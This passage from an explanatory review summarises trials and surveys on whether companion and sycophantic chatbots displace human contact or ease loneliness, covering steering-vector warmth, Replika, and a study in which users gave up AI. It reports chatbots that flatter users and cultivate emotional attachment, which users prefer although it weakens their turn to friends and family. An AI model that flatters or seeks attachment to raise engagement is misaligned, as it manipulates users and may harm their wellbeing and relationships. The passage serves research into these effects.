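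In the last study, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without knowing which was which, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A firm that based its design on users' choices would therefore tend to pick the version that weakens their preference for friends and family, although these users had exchanged only a few messages with each version.

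### Relationship-seeking at different strengths

A chatbot can also build a bond without agreeing with everything the user says. It can do so through *relationship-seeking* behaviour, such as claiming to have feelings, sharing supposed personal experiences and appearing invested in the user. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the strength of this behaviour as a drug trial varies the dose.

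A language model represents the text it is working on as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a *steering vector*, another list of numbers that pushes these representations towards relationship-seeking replies, and added a multiple of it as the model wrote:

steered representation = original representation + λ × steering vector

Meta's Llama 3.1 behaves as usual when λ is 0, is very warm and personal when λ is 1, and is cold and formal when λ is −1. Users can't easily talk the model out of this behaviour, though they might be able to if it came from a written instruction.

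The trial included 2,028 adults chosen to resemble the UK population. Each talked to a model at one of five strengths for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. This table compares the versions above 0 with those below it:

| Rating out of 100 | Average lead of the relationship-seeking versions | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is | 7.4 points | lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
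| How helpful it is | 0.2 points (not significant) | no significant change in the lead |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points | fell in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Sadness when conversations end | 6.0 points | rose in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points | – |

People liked the relationship-seeking versions less over time, yet became more attached to them. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction research, in which people keep wanting something even though they enjoy it less. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one additional person showed this pattern. Among people who also talked about emotional topics instead of politics, it was about one additional person for every 11.

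Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, which makes it less alarming. At the end, 44% took extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, though some may just have been polite, as many people are to machines. In a separate group that had talked to the chatbot only once, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two groups, so this comparison is only suggestive.

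Engagement and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth, around 0.5, and people reacted less well to the warmest version. A firm that tested several levels and kept the most engaging one would therefore probably choose one that also produces strong attachment, even without intending to. A one-day test would overestimate how much people would like that version a month later.

Chatbots already seem to be moving in this direction. Kirk and colleagues had an AI model score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking, on a scale of 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the trial's model at 0.28, somewhat below the peak. The trend doesn't show why developers built warmer models. They may have wanted more engagement, or they may have trained on users' ratings of short conversations, in which warmth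 is most appealing.

A month of using relationship-seeking AI had no discernible effect on emotional health or on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The margins of error rule out effects larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation. People felt better straight after talking to a relationship-seeking version, but this benefit faded. The trial found that people became attached to the chatbot, but found no sign that their social lives had suffered.

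The study also casts some doubt on the idea that a chatbot's memory ties users to it. Half the participants had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, and they noticed, but this had little effect on how much they liked the chatbot. But they had only a few hours of small talk with it, while a companion app may hold years of conversation.

The two trials differed on one result, as participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial felt more understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, while those in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt less understood. Perhaps people tire of a chatbot's displays of affection sooner than of its agreement. The conversations also differed, since everyone in the first trial discussed personal problems and half of those in the second discussed government policy.

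### Time with other people

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked more directly about time with other people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text or one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with it. After four weeks and more than 300,000 messages, neither the mode nor the type of conversation had significantly affected people's loneliness, contact with others, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it.

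People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever version they had. Critics of chatbots tend to cite this result, but it doesn't come from the random assignment. Loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot more, as the compensation argument suggests.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 Americans recruited online to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to a summary by De Freitas.

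Some Replika users reported effects on their relationships with family and friends. Those who most wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it that way reported larger effects. But the main measure did not distinguish good effects from bad ones, so a user who became more patient with her brother because of Replika would count the same as one who stopped calling him.

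A newer experiment did find that chatbots affect contact with other people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses for AI services, and the researchers also checked whether participants had sent messages from their ChatGPT accounts on any device.

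Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even so, people who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group. They also reported 0.18 standard deviations more in-person interaction and felt more supported. The gap in time spent socialising widened over the two weeks, while time spent working didn't change significantly.

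Participants' accounts suggest how this happened. About 8% said they had turned to people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Another 9% said they had more free time or fewer distractions. But 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives, about as many as noticed an improvement.

Asking another person for a recipe can lead to a longer conversation, but someone who gets the recipe from a chatbot does not need to ask. A chatbot with no engagement target could displace such conversations just as well, so this experiment is much better evidence about the product than about the incentive to maximise engagement.

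The removal test indicates that most of these users still had other people to turn to. If ChatGPT had been their only company, losing it should have made them lonelier, but within two weeks they were in touch with more people. However, the study accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who depended on it most.

People's expectations may also have shaped their answers, as in the experiment that blocked phone internet. About 26% of the comparison group dropped out, against 14% of those who gave up AI for longer, who stood to earn an $80 bonus. The comparison group could earn less than $6. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for the uneven dropout, but no adjustment can fully correct for differences they didn't measure.

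The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after people could use AI again, at 0.16 standard deviations. Those who had given it up for longer said they now used it less, although ChatGPT's records showed no significant difference in use. This group may have kept up some of the contacts they had made. If so, the displacement was fairly easy to reverse.

### Trials in which chatbots helped

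Chatbots can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a paper led by De Freitas, describes a week-long study in which people rated their loneliness before and after talking to a chatbot. Their ratings averaged 36.6 beforehand and fell by an estimated 7.6 points. People had underestimated how much the chatbot would help. Loneliness also fell gradually in a comparison group without the chatbot, perhaps because the daily check-ins made people feel cared for. A researcher quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review says the paper shows that AI companions can relieve loneliness "on par with human interactions".

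UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a Canadian trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues. They randomly assigned 296 first-year students to one daily activity for two weeks: chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting a student they didn't know, or writing one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Chatting with Sam improved students' mood more than journaling did but had no more effect on their loneliness.

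These results are compatible if a chatbot helps for an hour or so without changing how lonely someone feels in general. Li suggests that the students needed a chance to care for someone as well as to be cared for. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. If chatbot conversations replace conversations with people, users may therefore have fewer chances to care for someone.

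The students could easily meet people, though, and the researchers had found them a partner. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults. Even an hour of relief may help someone who has nobody to text. The students who texted each other were also the most likely to continue after the study, which counts against the fear that people who try a supportive chatbot will necessarily prefer it to human company.

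### People who already rely on chatbots

The trials mostly give chatbots to people who might not have chosen them. Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who already relied on a chatbot for emotional support. For most of them, it filled gaps in their care rather than replacing existing support.

In some accounts, people already lacked support when they turned to a chatbot, so the chatbot hadn't driven them away from it. One man had stopped going to therapy because of the cost, then used a chatbot to examine his thoughts. Others had moved for work or study and lost touch with their therapists and friends. One woman wished she had a person to talk to and said she would not want anyone else in her position.

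Other cases are harder to classify. One participant used the chatbot for "questions that I would ask friends who just weren't available at the time". Another didn't want to spend time with friends complaining about her life, because people "get fatigued". The chatbot filled a gap if she would otherwise have kept her complaints to herself. If she would eventually have told a friend, it displaced a conversation, though it may also have spared the friendship some strain.

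Vecchione and colleagues also warn that a chatbot can gradually displace therapy and friendships. They found signs of dependence in their interviews. One man, for example, noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" after he cut back from using his chatbot for hours at a time. But their evidence that friendships weaken comes mainly from other researchers, including Ibrahim and colleagues.

Their finding about gaps doesn't contradict the removal experiment, because the two studies mostly concern different needs. The interviewees described emotional support, which many found expensive or embarrassing to ask for. Zhao and colleagues' participants mainly used AI for practical tasks. Someone may remember that she had no therapist but never notice that she has stopped asking her father how to fix things. Interviews would therefore tend to reveal a lack of emotional support but miss a decline in asking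 other people for practical help.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later, a longer period than any trial has covered. Respondents who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

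Displacement would produce this link, but Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use and time with others in the same survey, so the link could also come from people who lost friends for some other reason and then turned to Character.AI. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for people's earlier well-being and later use. Almost two-thirds of the original participants were missing from the second survey.

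Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year to see whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness or the reverse. When people used chatbots more for company, they later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but more use did not significantly predict less connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Because the broader measure is more stable, their results support compensation (lonely people turning to chatbots) at least as well as displacement (chatbots drawing people away from others).

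### Comparison groups, assigned use and short trials

What each trial can show about displacement depends on what it compared:

| Trial | What people used | Compared with | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | sycophantic chatbot | neutral chatbot | three weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues | relationship-seeking chatbot | cold, formal chatbot | four weeks |
| Fang and colleagues | voice or text, various topics | other versions of the same chatbot | four weeks |
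| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika | word games | three weeks |
| UBC News | supportive chatbot | another student, or a journal | two weeks |
| Zhao and colleagues | no AI for two weeks | no AI for one day | two weeks |

The first two trials come closest to measuring the effect of the incentive, because a firm that optimises for engagement has to choose between versions like these. But the differences between the trial versions are more extreme than in a real launch decision. A firm without an engagement target would be unlikely to remove every affirming phrase, since users are sometimes right, and few firms would sell a chatbot as cold as the coldest in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

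The comparisons also help explain why Ibrahim and colleagues found no change in time with other people while Zhao and colleagues found more contact. People in the Ibrahim trial had the same number of conversations whichever chatbot they used. Outside a trial, people may use a commercial chatbot more if they like it better, and that could displace more of their time with others. A trial that fixes the number of conversations can't detect this effect.

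Assigned use was also light. Ten minutes a day with Replika for three weeks comes to three and a half hours, and Kirk and colleagues' participants spent no more than that over a month. Even if all that time had come out of time with friends, a survey might not have detected the loss. By contrast, some participants in Vecchione and colleagues' diary study had sessions of up to four hours.

On the other hand, people in a trial have a reason to keep using a chatbot they would otherwise abandon. Zhang and colleagues reached 439 Character.AI users a second time, and 108 of them had stopped using it. Trials that assign people to use a chatbot may therefore understate the effect on those who grow attached to it and overstate the effect on those who would soon have lost interest.

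The evidence is mixed on whether a small effect seen over three weeks would grow into a large one over several years. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the shift in where people wanted to seek advice appeared early and then persisted without obviously accelerating. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, though daily time spent on it made no difference. Long-standing users may have lost more contact with other people over the years, or they may have differed from newer users from the start.

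Some users may be affected far more than average. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that people with weaker social ties were more affected, but Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from AI companions. That study observed people's existing habits, so loneliness may again have come before the chatbot use.

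Like most of the social media experiments, these trials changed participants' habits but not those of their friends. When one of Zhao and colleagues' participants gave up ChatGPT and rang her sister, the sister was still available to talk. If the sister also takes her problems to a chatbot, she rings less often, and the participant loses those calls even if she doesn't use a chatbot herself.
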